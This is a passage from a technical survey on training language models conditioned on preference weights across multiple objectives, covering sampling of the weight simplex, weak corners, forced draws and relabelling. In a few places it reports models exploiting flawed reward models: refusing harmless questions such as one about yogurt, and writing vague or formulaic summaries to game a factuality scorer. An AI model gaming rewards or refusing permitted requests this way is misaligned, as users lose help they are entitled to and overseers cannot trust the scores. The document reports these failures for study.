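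The training algorithm is plausibly part of the cause, because PPO, unlike DPO, uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. The amount of training could also matter, since BeaverTails has 30,000 training prompts and HH-RLHF has 161,000. To separate these causes, experimenters would need a run that changes only the algorithm and keeps the same number of responses and the same sampled weights.

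How the weights enter the model also affects steering. In Wang and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, a version that mixed only the final layer stayed in a small region of the front, while versions that mixed the attention layers or the whole network steered smoothly. Karouzos and Aletras got a helpfulness span about six times as wide from LambdaMix as from a prompt-conditioned model trained on the same number of responses. So a developer who finds a flat front has several things to check besides the concentration.

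### What an eleven-point sweep can miss

MO-ODPO trains and tests on the same eleven settings. A model could treat "0.4" and "0.5" as unrelated labels, learn a good behaviour for each, and produce an excellent front without learning anything about the weights in between. The published sweeps would not reveal this. LambdaMix's test was somewhat harder because most of its eleven test settings were not among its four main training vectors, although its early training covered some of that range.

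The spacing of the test settings also limits what the experiments can show. At a KL strength of 0.01, which Gupta and colleagues used, the best behaviour can switch almost completely between two neighbouring test settings, as in the answer-or-refuse example. A sweep in steps of 0.1 can show that the model switched somewhere in an interval but not whether it switched at the right place, which is what extra draws in the middle should improve.

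Lowering the concentration from 1 to 0.3 adds draws near the corners and removes them from the middle, so either change could have caused the collapse at low concentration on Anthropic-HH. A cleaner experiment would add corner draws while keeping the number of middle draws fixed, or remove middle draws without replacing them.

All of these concentration experiments used two objectives. A concentration of 1 gives uniform draws, which land near a corner far less often as objectives are added, so it favours the centre much more with five objectives than with two. The best values from the two-objective experiments therefore shouldn't carry over unchanged to larger numbers of objectives.

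Noise between runs could also explain some of these differences. Gupta and colleagues report one run per experiment. Lee and colleagues repeated their main experiments with five random seeds, but they plot the fronts for fixed concentrations without any measure of spread. Their main results give a rough idea of the noise to expect, with the standard deviation of their method's hypervolume at 2% to 3% of the mean on BeaverTails and 8% on summarisation. Noise of that size is too small to explain a front collapsing to one point, but the choice between neighbouring concentrations, such as 0.7 and 1 on TL;DR, could easily come out differently in a second run.

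The scores also depend on the reward models used in training. Lee and colleagues found that, on HH-RLHF, policies with most of the weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, but a held-out reward model penalised them. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the concentration comparison with the held-out model, so a concentration of 5 might no longer come out ahead for harmlessness and helpfulness.

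### A test with held-out weights

A better experiment would keep some weights out of training. A developer could print the weights to two decimal places and redraw whenever the weight on helpfulness is 0.42–0.48 or 0.82–0.88. Three concentrations (0.3, 1 and 5) with five seeds each would take 15 runs, and another 15 would use the same concentrations with nothing excluded. The second set is necessary because the gaps remove different shares of the draws at different concentrations. The gap near the centre removes about 16% of draws at a concentration of 5 and 3% at 0.3.

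The developer would then test every model in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 settings. With 300 prompts and one sampled response to each, that comes to 30,300 responses per model, slightly fewer than LambdaMix generated in training. To save computation, the developer could start with steps of 0.05 and use the finer steps only around the gaps and the steepest parts of the curve.

Experimenters can compare the scalarised return inside each gap between models that trained there and models that didn't. If the returns match, the models with the gap have generalised from neighbouring weights. If the return dips only in the models with the gap, the cause is missing coverage. A jump that appears in both sets of models must have some other cause, and training specialists on either side of it can show whether the objective itself produces one.

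At least one gap should cover a range of weights where specialists' scores change quickly. Where scores barely change, even a model that had memorised separate labels could pass by repeating its behaviour at a neighbouring weight. The developer may have to move the gaps after a pilot run. The test would be hardest for models that read their weights as text, since they would have to respond sensibly to "0.45" after training on numbers around it but never on that one.

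## Are corners weak because training rarely visits them?

With five objectives and uniform sampling, only about three of 30,000 draws land near any one corner, so rarity is an obvious possible cause when a model does badly there. But corners also differ from other weight vectors in a way that more sampling can't change. At a corner, one reward model has all the weight, so nothing in the training objective keeps the scores on the other objectives from falling.

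A corner is weak if its score falls well below the best achievable there, even if that score is high. Lee and colleagues observe that, on BeaverTails, the scalarised return was far higher at both corners than near the centre. Even a perfect model would tend to show this pattern, because a request for one objective requires no compromise. Suppose a model scores 9 at a corner and 6.5 at equal weights, while the best achievable scores are 10 and 6.6. The corner has the higher score, but its shortfall is 1 point, compared with 0.1 at equal weights. Researchers usually use specialists to estimate this shortfall.

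### How specialists do at their own corners

Wang and colleagues made this comparison with three summarisation rewards, for factual support, overlap with a reference summary, and overall quality. They tested 13 weight vectors and compared each method's score, after subtracting the KL penalty, with that of Rewarded Soups. Rewarded Soups at a corner is the specialist for that objective. The specialists did better than the conditioned policies at the corners, but the conditioned policy that mixes all its parameters consistently did better than the averaged specialists at the intermediate weights.

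The paper rightly calls the corner result expected, since a fully trained specialist shouldn't lose at its own corner. The result alone therefore doesn't show why the conditioned policy fell short.

The conditioned policy is plausibly weak at the corners because it trained so little near them. Each specialist trained for 10,000 steps, all at its own corner. The conditioned policy trained for 30,000 steps with uniformly sampled weights, and only about 300 of those steps gave any particular objective a weight of at least 0.9. With uniform sampling, it would need a million steps to get 10,000 that close to each corner.

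Measured by the total weight on each objective, however, the budgets were equal. Each objective had an average weight of one third, so its weights over the 30,000 steps added up to about 10,000, the same as for its specialist. But the conditioned policy received this reward signal mostly in mixtures, where the other two objectives also influenced the updates.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern with two objectives. They trained a specialist on each objective with online DPO, then merged the two. The specialists scored highest on their own objectives, but the merged models made worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO, the conditioned policy. Gupta and colleagues attribute the worse trade-offs to each specialist doing poorly on the objective it hadn't trained on. Each specialist trained at its own corner for one full pass through the data. MO-ODPO made two passes, but at a concentration of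 1, rounding sends 5% of draws to each corner, so it trained at each corner for about a tenth of a pass.

The same paper also trained one specialist at each of five weight vectors and tested them without merging. This took 2.5 times as much compute in total as MO-ODPO, but the resulting front was only comparable to MO-ODPO's. Much of the weakness at intermediate weights therefore seems to come from merging, since specialists trained directly at those weights did not have it.

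Karouzos and Aletras got the opposite result at the extremes. Each specialist had as large a training budget as the entire LambdaMix run, which made about 120 of its 500 updates near each corner. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix with 40% of the weight on helpfulness scored 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness. No specialist reached either score, not even the two trained on a single objective. On Qwen3.6-27B, at least one LambdaMix setting dominated each specialist.

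A helpfulness specialist that is less helpful than a compromise model can't be close to its optimum. Perhaps 500 updates were too few, or LambdaMix's two adapters learned faster together than a specialist's single adapter. Either way, a conditioned model can be trained far less at the corners than the specialists are and still match or beat them, although both may be well short of the best possible scores.

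| Experiment | One corner specialist's training | Conditioned policy's training near that corner | Highest single-objective scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, three rewards | 10,000 steps | About 300 of 30,000 steps | Specialists |
| Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic-HH | 1 pass through the data | About 0.1 of 2 passes | Specialists |
| Karouzos and Aletras, Qwen3.5-9B | 32,000 responses | About 7,700 of 32,000 responses | Conditioned policy |

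The specialists had roughly 33, 10 and 4 times as much training near the corner, and they lost their lead only where the ratio was smallest. We would expect this if corners were weak because training rarely visits them, but the evidence is weak because the experiments also differ in their models, algorithms and tasks.

### An objective with no weight

A corner can be weak even if training samples no other weights. Lee and colleagues cite a standard result from multi-objective optimisation. If every weight is positive, any solution that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If some weights are zero, as they are at a corner, the solution may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. This means that no other solution is better on every objective, but another may match it on the requested objective and be better on the rest.

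Suppose a model has two ways to decline a hazardous request. A curt refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and a refusal that suggests a safe alternative scores 4 and 9. With all the weight on harmlessness, both have a weighted score of 9, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Moving 1% of the weight to helpfulness changes the scores to 8.92 and 8.95, so the reward then favors the refusal that suggests an alternative.

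With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's proportions between responses with equal weighted scores. If the starting model gives the curt refusal 80% of the time, the optimal policy at the harmlessness corner does too, and its average helpfulness is 1.6. At $\beta=0.2$, putting 10% of the weight on helpfulness raises the share of better refusals from 20% to 53% and average helpfulness to 2.6, while harmlessness stays at 9. Sampling the corner more often in training would not produce this improvement, because giving the curt refusal 80% of the time is already optimal there.

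Giving every objective a little weight avoids these needless losses, and the cost to the main objective is limited. With two objectives, let the main one have weight $1-\varepsilon$ and the other $\varepsilon$. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the best policy under these weights falls short of the highest achievable score on the main objective by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times(\text{range of scores on the other objective})$$

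When the other objective gets a small weight $\varepsilon$, any loss on the main objective has to bring at least as large a gain on the other, after weighting. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the other objective's scores range over 8 points, the loss is at most 0.42. A developer could therefore treat a request for "100% harmless" as 95/5 without giving up much harmlessness.

Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups, offers some indirect evidence for this. It trains its specialists on skewed mixtures of the rewards instead of at the corners, then accounts for the skew when it merges them. In Lee and colleagues' BeaverTails tests, which used 70/30 mixtures, its average hypervolume on harmlessness and helpfulness was 9.5, compared with 8.8 for Rewarded Soups. On humour and helpfulness, it was 7.0, compared with 5.5. However, the two methods differ in both their training weights and their merging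 formula, and 30% is far more than a tie-breaker needs. The front also collapsed at some other mixtures, including 60/40.

A conditioned policy may get some of this protection without any change to its training, because habits it learns at 95/5 can carry over to the corner. A corner specialist has no neighbouring weights to learn from. This could partly explain why Gupta and colleagues' specialists did so poorly on their other objective, although some of that loss comes from the trade-off itself.

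### One reward model on its own

At a corner, all the weight is on one reward model, so the others can't correct its flaws. In the clearest example, Lee and colleagues' HH-RLHF policies refused to discuss yogurt. The training reward model favoured this refusal, but a held-out reward model penalised it.

On the half of the front where harmlessness had more weight, increasing that weight further lowered both harmlessness and helpfulness, as scored by the held-out reward models. The training reward model had learned from comparisons in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, where people were often trying to elicit harmful answers. It probably learned to favour refusals in general, because a refusal was so often the better response in that data.

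Rare sampling can't explain these refusals, because the paper found them in every method it tested, including one that uses a separate specialist for each weight vector and trains it only at that setting. Sampling corners more often would only teach a conditioned policy to refuse more reliably.

A small weight on helpfulness might not be enough to fix the problem either. Suppose the harmlessness model prefers the refusal by $a$ points and the helpfulness model prefers the answer by $b$. The refusal has the higher weighted score until the weight on helpfulness reaches $a/(a+b)$, so a weight of 5% corrects the error only if $a$ is less than $b/19$. If the language model keeps refusing until the two weights are almost equal, $a$ must be nearly as large as $b$, and the reward model itself needs fixing.

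The problem didn't show up on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. A reward model that favours every refusal can therefore look excellent on a test set of hazardous requests, so developers need to test on harmless prompts too. He and colleagues asked their own conditioned model for the real identity of the Green Arrow, a comic-book hero, and it answered "Oliver Queen" even with 91% of the weight on harmlessness. This is one selected response and not a refusal rate, but it suggests that a heavy weight on harmlessness doesn't have to produce refusals of innocent questions.

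Summarisation rewards have similar weaknesses. With 80% of the weight on factual support, one of Wang and colleagues' models summarised an article about record television ratings as "The Super Bowl has attracted a huge audience." The sentence is hard to contradict but leaves out the numbers. At equal weights, the same model gave an audience of 120.8 million. In a separate experiment that focused on factual support, the researchers mixed in 10% of the word-overlap reward to stop the model from exploiting the factuality scorer.

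Gupta and colleagues saw another likely case of exploitation in a comparison model they trained with a policy gradient. With 80% of the weight on factual support, most of its summaries included a sentence beginning "The post is about". Like the Super Bowl summary, these responses came from well inside the simplex. A reward model's flaws have the most influence at its corner, but they can also affect behaviour well away from it.

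### How the weights reach the model

In models that mix parameters, a requested weight also controls how much each set of parameters learns. Wang and colleagues show that the update to the $i$-th set is proportional to $w_i$, so a set with zero weight gets no update. The same is true of LambdaMix's adapters. A draw exactly at one corner therefore trains only that corner's adapter. If every draw were at a corner, the adapters would learn separately, like the specialists in Rewarded Soups.

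Away from the corners, other objectives also influence each adapter. When objective $i$'s adapter receives an update, its size is proportional to $w_i$, and the reward for objective $j$ has weight $w_j$ in it. Averaged over a Dirichlet distribution with $k$ objectives and equal concentrations $\alpha$, the share of reward weight that belongs to the adapter's own objective is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[w_i]}=\frac{\alpha+1}{k\alpha+1}$$

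Under uniform sampling, this is 67% for two objectives, 50% for three and only 18% for ten. At the corner, the adapter is then used alone after being trained mostly in mixtures. Lowering the concentration to 0.3 raises the figure for three objectives to 68%, so a developer can reduce this problem by changing the sampling. The calculation ignores rescaling by the optimiser and differences in gradient strength between rewards.

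A model that receives preference weights as text needs information about what the objectives mean. Lee and colleagues found that removing the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt, leaving only the weights, reduced coverage at the extremes on both BeaverTails pairs, especially humour and helpfulness.

They attribute the larger effect on humour and helpfulness to a stronger conflict between those objectives, but they measured a weaker one. On BeaverTails, the rank correlation between rewards was −0.43 for humour and helpfulness, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness. The wording of the descriptions may be a better explanation. The humour classifier gave higher scores to short, casual replies, and the description included the instruction "keep it brief and casual". Someone who saw only the word "humour" would be more likely to try a joke. Without the description, the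 model has to learn from the rewards which replies score well, and extra corner draws would be a slower way to teach it than one sentence in the prompt.

The KL penalty can also hold a conditioned policy back more at the corners than elsewhere. With $k$ objectives and symmetric sampling, a policy that ignores its weights needs a penalty $k$ times weaker to match a corner specialist. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, it needs no such correction to match a specialist trained at equal weights. Changing the concentration doesn't remove this mismatch, so more corner draws would help only by teaching the model to use its weights.

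### Telling the causes apart

Training a specialist at the corner is a useful test, but the specialist could do better than the conditioned policy for several reasons. It gets more training at that weight, doesn't share its parameters with other settings, and doesn't have to interpret preference weights. To separate the effect of extra training from the other two, a developer can add corner draws to the conditioned policy's training while keeping all the existing draws.

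Every test needs scores from a held-out reward model, because a flawed training reward can make worse behaviour look like progress. The specialist should also be trained until its score levels off. Otherwise, it may do no better than the conditioned policy even when the corner has plenty of room for improvement. More than one cause can affect the same corner, so the results may combine several rows of this table.

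| Cause | With more corner draws | With a better reward model | With a specialist at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few draws | The shortfall shrinks and other weights hardly change | The shortfall remains | The specialist does better |
| Conflict with other weights over shared parameters | The shortfall shrinks but scores elsewhere fall | The shortfall remains | The specialist does better |
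| An objective with zero weight | The neglected objective still does badly | The neglected objective still does badly, unless the new reward breaks the ties | The specialist has the same problem, but one trained at 95/5 does not |
| A flawed reward model | The training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, and may fall | The bad behaviour goes away | The specialist behaves just as badly |
| Objectives the model doesn't understand | Progress is slow, and adding descriptions helps more | The shortfall remains | The specialist does better |
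| A KL penalty that is too strong for a shared model | Scores improve only as the model learns to use its weights, and lowering $\beta$ helps sooner | The shortfall remains | The specialist does better at the same $\beta$ |

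## Do denser sampling, forced corners and relabelled weights help?

A developer who suspects that training neglects part of the simplex can change the sampling before the run starts, usually with little or no extra compute. The effects of these changes are harder to determine, because most papers introduce them along with a new architecture or loss and test everything together. Calculating how many draws each change moves, and from where, can answer part of the question.

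### Spreading the draws evenly

Independent random draws leave some regions of the simplex with too few samples by chance. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the simplex into cells of equal size, called strata, and taking the same number of draws from each. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, use stratified sampling to train an agent that controls a mobile phone network. They build the cells from a regular lattice, sample uniformly within each cell and divide the cells among the parallel workers that collect experience.

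With three objectives, a developer could mark each side of the triangle in steps of 0.1 and draw lines parallel to the sides, which gives 100 small triangles of equal area. The small triangle at the first corner has corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). To pick a random point inside it, the program draws three weights that sum to 1, uniformly at random, and takes the weighted average of those corners. For example, a draw of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gives the weight vector (0.92, 0.05, 0.03).

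In a run of 30,000 draws, stratified sampling gives each of the 100 cells exactly 300. Independent uniform sampling also gives each cell 300 on average, but with a standard deviation of 17, so stratifying removes a fluctuation of about 6%. It helps more when there are few draws. With only 100 draws, independent sampling would leave about 37 cells empty, and stratified sampling would leave none.

The number of cells grows tenfold with each extra objective.

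| Objectives | Cells with sides of 0.1 | Draws per cell out of 30,000 | Share of cells left empty by independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3,000 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | Practically 0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 0.00003 | Practically all |

Five objectives are about the limit for cells of this size. Stratifying would fill the 500 or so cells that independent draws miss, but each cell would get only three draws. With ten objectives, the developer would need much larger cells. Sides of 0.5 give 512 cells and about 59 draws per cell, but the cell at each corner covers every weighting that gives that corner's objective half the weight or more. An even spread over that cell would still contain very few requests that give the objective 90% of the weight.

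Demirel and colleagues credit their improvement over earlier methods to a combination of exploration divided into strata, a new way of storing experience, a modified update rule and relabelled weights. Their comparison with those earlier methods doesn't show how much the strata contributed.

Training on the lattice points themselves would include the exact corners, which random draws from inside the cells miss. But a coarse lattice covers the weights unevenly, because most of its points give at least one objective no weight. For testing, Zhong and colleagues used steps of 0.2, which give 21 points for three objectives and 126 for five. At least one objective has no weight in 15 of the 21 points and in all of the 126 except the one with equal weights. Their ten-objective test used steps of 0.25, so no point could involve more than four objectives. A model trained only on that lattice would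 get no examples of balancing five.

Lowering the Dirichlet concentration is even simpler, and it moves draws to the corners. With five objectives, a concentration of 0.2 puts about 19% of draws near a corner, roughly the same share as uniform sampling with two objectives. But any given objective has less than 5% of the weight in about half of all draws, compared with 19% of draws under uniform sampling. One number controls both the corners and the middle, so a developer can't add draws to one without taking them from the other. This is a drawback for objectives that do better with more draws in the middle, as some pairs did in the experiments with two objectives.

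### Forcing corners and edges

A more direct remedy is to keep uniform sampling but replace some of the draws. ParetoSlider, the method for image and video generators, starts with a uniform Dirichlet draw. With a fixed probability, it replaces that draw with either an exact corner or, if there are more than two objectives, a point on an edge. To get an edge point, it picks two objectives at random and splits all the weight between them uniformly at random. The choice depends only on the prompt and the training step, so parallel machines working on the same prompt use the same weights.

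The paper doesn't give the override probability. Its ablations compare ways of feeding the weights into the network and ways of combining the rewards, but every version uses the same sampling. In a test that traded photorealism against a sketch style, ParetoSlider had a hypervolume of 0.870, compared with 0.435 for five models trained separately at fixed weights. Those models also lacked the conditioning and combined their rewards differently, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of forced corners. It provides no evidence about forced edges, because the edge rule applies only to three or more objectives and the paper's hypervolume comparisons all use two.

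Zhong and colleagues also raise the probability of corners, but they don't say by how much or test the change. They explain in their appendix that the aim is to make each objective's own part of the adapter learn that objective. Each objective has a pair of trainable vectors that the network scales by the requested weight. At a corner, the other objectives' vectors switch off, and the remaining pair has to work with only the parameters that all the objectives share. A model that receives its preference weights as text has no such separate parts, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

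Since neither paper gives a figure, suppose that a developer forces 10% of 30,000 draws onto corners and leaves the rest uniform.

| Objectives | Draws with at least 0.9 on a given objective, uniform | The same with 10% forced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,270 |
| 5 | 3 | 603 |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 300 |

Forcing some draws to the corners gives the model 10% fewer draws everywhere else. With three objectives, forcing puts 13% of all draws near a corner. Lowering the concentration to 0.5 puts 15% there, but it cuts the density of draws at equal weights by 59%.

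Forcing some draws to the corners also gives performance there more weight in the average. In the earlier example with two policies, under uniform sampling over three objectives, a gain of just over 0.006 elsewhere was enough to offset a loss of 0.2 near the corners. With 10% of draws forced, the gain would have to be 0.029.

However, the forced draws all land on a few exact points. With ten objectives, training would include each corner 300 times, but only about five of the remaining 27,000 uniform draws would give any objective a weight of 0.7 or more. If a user asked for 85% harmlessness, the model would have to generalise from both sides. Exact corners also give the other objectives no weight, so nothing breaks ties between equally harmless responses. Forcing draws to 95%, with the last 5% shared among the other objectives, would avoid the ties with the same number of draws.

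Edges use up the budget faster than corners because their number grows faster as objectives are added. If half the forced draws went to edges, a run with three objectives would get 500 draws at each corner and 500 on each edge. A run with ten objectives, which has 45 edges, would get 150 at each corner and 33 on each edge. Training would still never include requests that involve exactly three, four or five of the ten objectives. A developer could cover them by first drawing the number of objectives to include, with equal probability from one to ten, then choosing which ones and dividing the weight among them. But only a tenth of the draws would then fall in the interior, where all ten objectives have some weight.

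### Starting in the middle and widening

Some methods change the sampling over the course of training according to a timetable. LambdaMix takes its schedule from Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, a method called PaLoRA for networks that learn several supervised tasks at once. Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four fixed vectors $a$, which are the two corners, the midpoint and one random draw. At update $s$, which runs from 0 to 499, they train on

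$$w_i = \frac{(a_i+10^{-8})^{s/150}}{\sum_j (a_j+10^{-8})^{s/150}}$$

At the first update the exponent is 0, so all four vectors have equal weights. At update 150 it is 1, so the vectors have their original values. After that it keeps rising, and any vector that favours one objective moves further towards that objective's corner. The table shows a corner vector and, as an example, a random draw whose larger weight is 0.6.

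| Update | Larger weight, corner vector | Larger weight, random draw of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 38 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 499 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

For the corner vectors, the gradual widening ends after 8% of training. From then on, half of all updates are practically at a corner, compared with 10% in the example above. The widening is this fast because the constant in the formula is only $10^{-8}$. The constant is presumably there just to avoid raising zero to the power of zero. With a constant of $10^{-3}$, the corner vectors would take about 100 updates, instead of 38, to reach 0.99.

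LambdaMix's schedule moves away from equal weights quickly. By update 38, the variance of the weight on one objective across the four vectors is about 0.12, already more than the 0.083 of uniform sampling. A schedule that stayed near equal weights for longer would delay steering, because a model can't learn to steer from equal weights alone. LambdaMix's schedule adds no computation.

The best evidence for the schedule comes from the PaLoRA paper, which tested a network on identifying both of the overlapping handwritten digits in each MultiMNIST image. With the schedule, the model kept a valid Pareto front throughout training, whereas with random sampling and the same kind of adapters, the number of settings on the front went up and down. Dimitriadis and colleagues also ran a larger search that varied whether the weight vectors were fixed or drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whether sampling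 stayed constant or gradually widened, and whether there were 3, 5, 7 or 9 vectors.

These experiments isolate the effect of weight sampling better than most studies of language models do. But each image has a correct answer whatever the weights, so the network doesn't have to generate its own training data. In reinforcement learning, randomness in the generated responses also adds noise, so removing the randomness in the weights might make less difference.

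Karouzos and Aletras don't compare their schedule with an alternative, and their 50/50 control runs don't test whether the weights should widen gradually. Two more runs with the same budget would make a useful comparison, one using the four vectors at full spread from the first update and one using uniform draws. The uniform run would probably be more informative, because the other would differ from the original mainly in how long the random draw stays near the middle.

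### One pair of responses, many weights

Generating responses takes up much of the compute in online training, and reusing each response under several weight vectors could reduce this. The reward models don't take the weights as input, so their scores stay the same and only the weighted sum has to be recalculated. The language model still has to process the response again under each new weight vector.

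How much this teaches depends on the pair. Suppose response A scores 0.3 more than response B on helpfulness and 0.1 less on harmlessness. With weight $t$ on helpfulness, A's lead in the weighted score is

$$0.3t - 0.1(1-t) = 0.4t - 0.1$$

which is zero at $t=0.25$. B is the preferred response below that weight and A above it. If a developer labels the pair at eleven settings from 0 to 1, B wins at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and A wins at the other eight. The labels at 0.2 and 0.3 locate the switch, and the other nine repeat one or the other.

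The repeats can still help, because a model that hasn't yet learned that "0.9" is close to "0.8" may need to see both. But they contain no new information about which response is better, so a developer who counts eleven examples where there are really two will overestimate the size of the dataset. Labels near the switch are the most informative about where behaviour should change, but they also matter least to the user. Choosing the wrong response loses only 0.02 points at a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.3 points at a weight of 1.

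In general, if A leads by $a$ on helpfulness and trails by $b$ on harmlessness, the label changes when the helpfulness weight is $b/(a+b)$. If A is better on both, the label never changes. Lee and colleagues' two summarisation rewards ranked about 44% of response pairs in the same order, and relabelling those pairs under more weights would only produce copies of the same label. Algorithms that use the size of the reward get slightly more from extra weights, because A's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.3 as the weight rises from 0.3 to 1, but that lead is still calculated from the same two score differences.

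Perturbing the weights is a milder form of augmentation. If the program adds a little noise to a weight vector and uses the result both as the model's input and to combine the rewards, it has drawn a different weight vector. This can fill the gaps between the points of a grid. If the program perturbs only the input, some labels will be wrong. With uniform noise of up to 0.05 either way, the pair above would get the wrong label in about 2.5% of cases, all of them at weights between 0.2 and 0.3. Noise can also push a weight above 1. The same noise would do this to a weight of 0.98 in 30% of cases, and cutting those weights back to 1 would produce exact corner draws that the developer may not have intended.

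### Responses written for someone else

A deeper problem with reusing responses is that a model asked for harmlessness mostly writes harmless responses. In the answer-or-refuse example at $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy answers 12% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.3 and 88% of the time at 0.7. If a developer generates a pair of responses at 0.3 and relabels it for 0.7, both responses are refusals in 78% of cases, and comparing two refusals can't teach the model to answer.

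A developer can correct for the mismatch by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. An answer generated at 0.3 would count 7.4 times as much at 0.7, and a refusal 0.14 times as much, so the estimate would rest on a few heavily weighted responses. By the usual formula for effective sample size, eight responses generated at 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.2 generated at 0.7. More than a third of these groups of eight contain no answer. Moving only from 0.3 to 0.4 loses much less information, since eight responses are then equivalent to about 6.6.

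So reusing responses is reasonable between neighbouring weights but works poorly between distant ones. The weaker the KL penalty, the closer the weights need to be. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy at weight 0.3 answers only 0.03% of the time, so nearly every group of eight responses would consist entirely of refusals.

Relabelling comes from an area where this problem is less severe. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. The agent stores each action, what happened next and the separate reward for each objective. None of these depends on the weights once the agent has acted, so the algorithm can train on the same stored step with new, randomly drawn weight vectors. Yang and colleagues compare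 this with Hindsight Experience Replay, an earlier technique that reuses an agent's failed attempts at one goal as training data for another.

Their method also shares solutions between weight vectors. Suppose the agent, while working under weights $w'$, has found behaviour that would be ideal for $w$. An ordinary update for $w$ uses only the action values learned under $w$, so it misses the better behaviour. Their "envelope" update scores the values learned under every sampled weight vector by $w$ and uses the best. Demirel and colleagues build on the same update.

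Policy-gradient training of a language model estimates the effect of a change to the model from responses that the current model has just generated under the given preference weights. It doesn't use a stored table of action values, so the Q-learning argument doesn't directly apply. Even in Q-learning, if the agent never took an action under any weights, there is no record of that action to relabel.

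The choice of new weights also matters. Yang and colleagues draw them from a distribution that the developer controls, so relabelling keeps the intended coverage. Bonin and colleagues found relabelling harmful when it replaced every weight vector requested during an attempt with a single one, the trade-off the agent achieved. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a benefit from replaying experience with preferences assigned in hindsight, so the harm isn't universal and may depend on how varied the agent's behaviour already is.

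The same narrowing could happen in a language model. In the hunting example, the refusal's scores of 1 and 9 convert to a weight of 0.10 on helpfulness. The list with legal advice gives 0.62, and the list without it gives 0.82. Each response is the best of the three at its new weights, so the labels are correct. But training would cover at most three helpfulness weights for this prompt, none above 0.82, however many the developer had drawn.

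### Teaching the model to tell two weights apart

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, use a second weight vector in a different way. They noticed that MO-ODPO, Gupta and colleagues' online DPO method, produced widely scattered scores at any one setting and heavily overlapping scores at different settings. Their method, MI-EPO, draws two weight vectors, $w^+$ and $w^-$, independently from a Dirichlet distribution. The model generates two responses under $w^+$ only, and the reward models score them as usual. For each response $y$, training then adds a loss

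$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,w^+)}-\beta_w\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,w^-)}\right)$$

where $\beta_w$ sets the strength of the contrast. Training treats the first term inside the brackets as a constant, so the only way to reduce the loss is to make $y$ less probable under $w^-$. In effect, the model learns not to give one user the response it wrote for another. This needs no extra generation or reward scoring, though it roughly doubles the number of times the model has to compute the probability of a response.

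The name refers to mutual information, which here measures how much a response reveals about the weights that produced it. The crossed model in the earlier table, which behaved most harmlessly for users who wanted only helpfulness, would have as much mutual information as the responsive one. The contrast can therefore make behaviour differ between weight settings, but the ordinary preference loss has to determine which behaviour goes with which setting.

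Xie and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts with Alpaca-7B and on general conversations with Qwen3-8B, using 8,000 training examples for each. In the table, scatter measures how much scores vary between responses at the same setting, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | MO-ODPO | MI-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two objectives | Hypervolume | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| | Average scalarised return | 0.82 | 1.01 |
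| | Scatter | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Conversation, two objectives | Hypervolume | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| | Average scalarised return | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| | Scatter | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Conversation, three objectives | Hypervolume | 3.12 | 5.84 |
| | Average scalarised return | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| | Scatter | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The rise in scalarised return is the most useful result, because a crossed model could not produce it. According to Xie and colleagues, setting $\beta_w$ to zero turns MI-EPO into MO-ODPO, so the table would be an ablation of the contrast. But that equivalence isn't exact if the baseline follows the original method, because Gupta and colleagues label each pair by its combined score, while MI-EPO labels it once per objective and weights the resulting losses.

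The difference matters for the pair that switches at 0.25. At a helpfulness weight of 0.4, A has the higher combined score, so MO-ODPO labels A as preferred. MI-EPO gives 40% of the loss to the helpfulness label, which favours A, and 60% to the harmlessness label, which favours B. The total loss is lowest when the model prefers A with probability 0.4, and in general the best probability equals the helpfulness weight. Each weight therefore gives a different target, so extra weights no longer repeat the same one. However, the target no longer depends on the sizes of the score differences, and the preferred response changes at 0.5 instead of 0.25. A baseline that used MI-EPO's labels with $\beta_w=0$ would isolate the effect of this difference in labelling.

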